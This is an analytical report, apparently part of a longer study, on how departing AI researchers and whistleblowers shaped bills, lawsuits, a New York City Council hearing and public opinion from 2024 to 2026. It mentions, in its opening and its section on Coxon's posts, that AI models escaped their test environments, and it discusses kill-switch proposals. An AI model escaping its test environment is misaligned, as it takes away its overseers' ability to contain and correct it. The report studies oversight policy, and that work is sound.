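The finding about access to information carries over best to AI. A researcher whose job is to read test logs can notice, without looking for it, that a model has escaped its test environment, just as an accountant can notice false invoices.

The findings about fines and deterrence mostly don't apply to dangers that are legal. The SEC could punish the companies in these studies for misleading investors, and managers knew it. If a researcher reports that her company is lawfully training a model she considers too dangerous, her report can't lead to a larger fine, and managers have no enforcement to fear. The studies are much more relevant when a company breaks its own safety framework in California, fails to assess a serious risk in the European Union, or lies to its shareholders.

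Rewards have the same limitation, because a whistleblower promised a share of a fine gets nothing if there is no fine. The figures on retaliation may also overstate the danger for AI researchers, whose skills are in great demand. But most fraud whistleblowers did not have millions of dollars in unvested shares, so AI researchers may have more to lose even if they find another job quickly.

Fraud researchers can also tell roughly which accusations were right, because courts dismiss weak cases and companies pay to settle strong ones. No such record exists for predictions about superintelligence, so nobody can yet calculate how many of the warnings from former researchers were false alarms.

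### Four stages of influence

A departure can influence public bodies to very different degrees, and it helps to separate four stages:

1. *Attention.* People read about the warning, or officials mention it.
2. *Formal inquiry.* A body with legal powers calls witnesses or demands documents.
3. *Binding rule.* A law, court order or enforceable agreement requires a company to do something.
4. *Penalty.* A company pays, or loses something, for breaking a rule.

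Each stage can happen without the next one. In this section, a link between two events is documented if a public record or the decision-maker's own words connect them, and inferred if it rests on timing or resemblance.

### The 2024 departures and whistleblower bills

William Saunders testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, seven months after leaving OpenAI. The other witnesses were Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and two former employees of Google and Meta. Saunders's one claim that an investigator could check was that, for long periods, weak security would have let him or hundreds of other OpenAI engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He also said that a company like OpenAI might build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most valuable work, in as little as three years.

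Senator Grassley introduced S.1792 eight months later. The links between the departures and his bill vary in strength.

| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reports about OpenAI's exit papers prompted Grassley to question the company | Documented | His letter of August 2024 |
| The same kind of contract gave him a reason to legislate | Documented | His office pointed to restrictive agreements at AI companies when it announced the bill |
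| A sponsor of the bill knew of Saunders's testimony | Documented | Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, co-sponsored the bill |
| The testimony led to the bill's protection for reports of weak security | Inferred | The clause covers the weakness that Saunders described, but Leopold Aschenbrenner had raised a similar one |

There is therefore better evidence that the contracts led to S.1792 than that the Senate testimony did. Former employees who kept their exit papers and gave them to a reporter may have done more for the bill than anyone who testified. The federal response has so far included formal inquiry but no binding rule, because Congress has not passed the bill.

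California eventually adopted a binding rule, but the influence of former staff is harder to measure there. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a safety bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, before Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike left OpenAI. Its drafts seem to have included whistleblower protections from early on, so those departures can't have given him the idea. In August, Kokotajlo and Saunders publicly criticised OpenAI for opposing the bill. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, but he vetoed it.

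Wiener came back in early 2025 with SB 53, which at first consisted mainly of whistleblower protections and a plan for public computing power. He added the rules on safety frameworks later, and Newsom signed the bill that September. Wiener's early focus on whistleblowers suggests that the events at OpenAI had made their protection the easiest part of the bill to defend. If so, staff who stayed deserve credit as well as those who left.

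### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2024 it planned to free its commercial arm from the non-profit's control. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued to stop this. On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Steven Adler, asked the federal court to consider a brief on Musk's side. Drawing on inside knowledge that Musk's lawyers lacked, they said OpenAI's leaders had treated control by the non-profit as essential to the company's mission and had used it to recruit people. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but most of the brief concerned statements that OpenAI's own records could confirm or refute.

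Later that month, about ten former employees signed the Not For Private Gain campaign's open letter, which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. The company said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general.

That statement documents the officials' influence but does not mention the former employees, whose influence can only be inferred from the timing and from OpenAI conceding the main thing they had asked for. But Delaware's attorney general had told the court in December 2024 that she was already reviewing the plan, and charities in California were also campaigning against it. The former staff probably helped by supplying evidence of what OpenAI had promised, in a dispute that officials would have pursued anyway.

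The attorneys general completed their binding agreements with OpenAI in October 2025. This is the strongest outcome in which former researchers had a visible part. It depended on state officials' oversight of charitable assets, an unusual legal circumstance. Anthropic was never a charity, so its former staff could not use the same route.

The brief had much less effect on Musk's case. He seems to have lost at trial in May 2026 because he sued too late. If so, the jury never had to decide whether the former employees were right about OpenAI's promises. The brief may still have mattered outside the courtroom, since it put twelve named insiders on record three weeks before OpenAI changed its plan.

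Suchir Balaji's copyright allegation might have reached a court more directly. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over its training data, named him as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died later that month, before he could give evidence.

### Attention after Jacob Coxon's posts

Coxon's resignation has a documented link to the earlier ones. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he met Kokotajlo before leaving Anthropic, and Kokotajlo told him that quitting was the right decision. Coxon later told Fox News that he had not worked with any third parties. The meeting complicates that statement because Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts about AI, but discussing a decision with a former colleague is quite different from planning a campaign.

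Fortune (2026) compared how far three resignations had spread on X.

| Post | Reported views |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

The view counts cover different periods, and X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so they don't measure how many people read the posts. Even so, Coxon's post was displayed at least 16 times as often as Leike's, although Leike had led a team at OpenAI and was far better known in the field. Fortune considers the two posts nearly identical in substance, so most of the difference must come from something other than prominence or substance. One possible cause is Coxon's blunter wording, since Leike complained about safety culture while Coxon wrote about everyone dying by 2030. Events in the summer before Coxon's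 post may also have contributed.

Readers already had many reasons to worry. PBS treats the escapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their test environments as the background to the resignation. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* also covers nationwide protests against data centres in July. The title of the 15 September issue, listed in Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), credits the resignation with propelling AI risk "into the Public Eye". That seems fair for the first few days, because Coxon already had 115 million views by 9 September and Amodei did not publish his essay on slowing AI down until the 12th. From then on, four well-known executives were discussing a slowdown, and nobody can separate their effect from Coxon's.

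### Polls

Polls provide little evidence on whether the resignations and whistleblowing changed people's minds. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans several times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally so. The share who were more concerned rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in August 2023, the summer after ChatGPT became popular, and was 50 per cent in June 2025. The OpenAI resignations of 2024 therefore had no visible effect on this measure, though a question about daily life may miss fears about extinction.

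Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This suggests that AI had become a serious electoral issue, but the finding combines two subjects, so it would count a voter angry about her electricity bill or a data centre next door the same way as one who feared superintelligence. To measure Coxon's effect, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question about catastrophic risk shortly before 8 September and again before Amodei's essay appeared four days later.

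### The New York City Council hearing

The clearest official response to Coxon came from the New York City Council, where he testified in person on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted to pass a package of AI bills. He said that "we do not know how to control any AI system yet" and called for a slowdown in developing the most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner testified remotely. As of the start of December, Coxon does not seem to have testified before Congress or any court.

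The hearing counts as a formal inquiry because the council, unlike the three former researchers, could compel people to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned them they might be subpoenaed. Meta also sent a representative. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce a subpoena against it.

Menin's invitation shows that Coxon's testimony was linked to his fame, but it is much less clear whether he influenced her bills. One proposal before the council was a "kill switch" to shut down out-of-control AI systems, and members of Congress had proposed something similar in July. Coxon told the council that such tools might help in the short term but were unlikely to be enough. Another proposal would require outside validation of some systems before companies use them in the city. Evaluators and former staff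 had requested similar checks for years.

A third proposal, which Menin sponsored, would give whistleblowers part of any fine the city recovers from an AI company. The research on healthcare fraud supports this approach better than it supports job protection alone. But the awards would have to be large to make up for forfeited shares. Suppose the hypothetical researcher with the $4.8 million grant reports a violation at month 7 and loses her job. If the city fines her company $10 million and gives her a fifth, she receives $2 million, less than half of the $4.1 million in shares she forfeited. She might also wait years for the money, and she would get nothing if her company had broken no rule.

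### Washington before the midterm elections

Federal politicians were already writing AI bills when Coxon resigned, so he deserves little credit for them. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes the main ones.

| Proposal | Date | Relation to Coxon's posts of 8 September |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | More than six weeks earlier |
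| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | More than six weeks earlier |
| Ban on superintelligence, from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Announced 3 September | Five days earlier |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Announced 9 September | One day later, but its sponsors cited the attack on Hugging Face |
| Revised safety bill from John Thune and Amy Klobuchar | Reported 11 September | Three days later, but they had introduced the original in 2023 |

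The Sanders and Casar plan comes closest to what Coxon wanted because it also aimed to pause advanced AI development temporarily, but they announced it before he was publicly known. The two July bills appeared a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Coxon may have made other lawmakers more willing to support these proposals, but no sponsor is known to have said so.

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September. He wrote on Truth Social that no industry's leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them, and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". He aimed the post at the executives, who had endorsed a slower pace two days earlier. If Coxon influenced the president at all, it was mostly by adding to the pressure on those executives. Trump later backed the voluntary White House accord, which relies on the self-regulation that Menin had dismissed as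 unworkable.

Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one working week left before breaking until after the midterms, so substantial federal legislation was very unlikely that autumn regardless of what Coxon wrote. The delay is therefore poor evidence that lawmakers considered and dismissed his warning.

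### The next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Many incoming committee leaders have promised investigations, including into whether AI companies disclose their safety incidents, a subject former staff know a good deal about. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker in January, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some future committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

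More than two dozen House members from both parties have also joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and quickly assess incidents when AI systems malfunction. A caucus is an informal group and can't issue subpoenas, so its members will need a committee's help if a company refuses to answer.

A recent revision to Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) describes as the concern behind Coxon's resignation. Coxon may have influenced the revision, but this is unproven. Amodei had warned about the same process in his essay, and as the head of a leading developer he has much easier access to Congress. The bill was still a draft.

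No regulator or court seems to have penalised a frontier developer because of information from a departing researcher. Much of what these researchers said in public concerned lawful conduct, and confidentiality agreements kept other researchers from producing documents. The complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts was probably the most likely to lead to a penalty, because it alleged a breach of a specific rule.

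From January, an incoming committee with subpoena power could demand the two internal Anthropic papers that Sharma named and the Pentagon contract that Turner criticised, without asking either man to break a promise of confidentiality.
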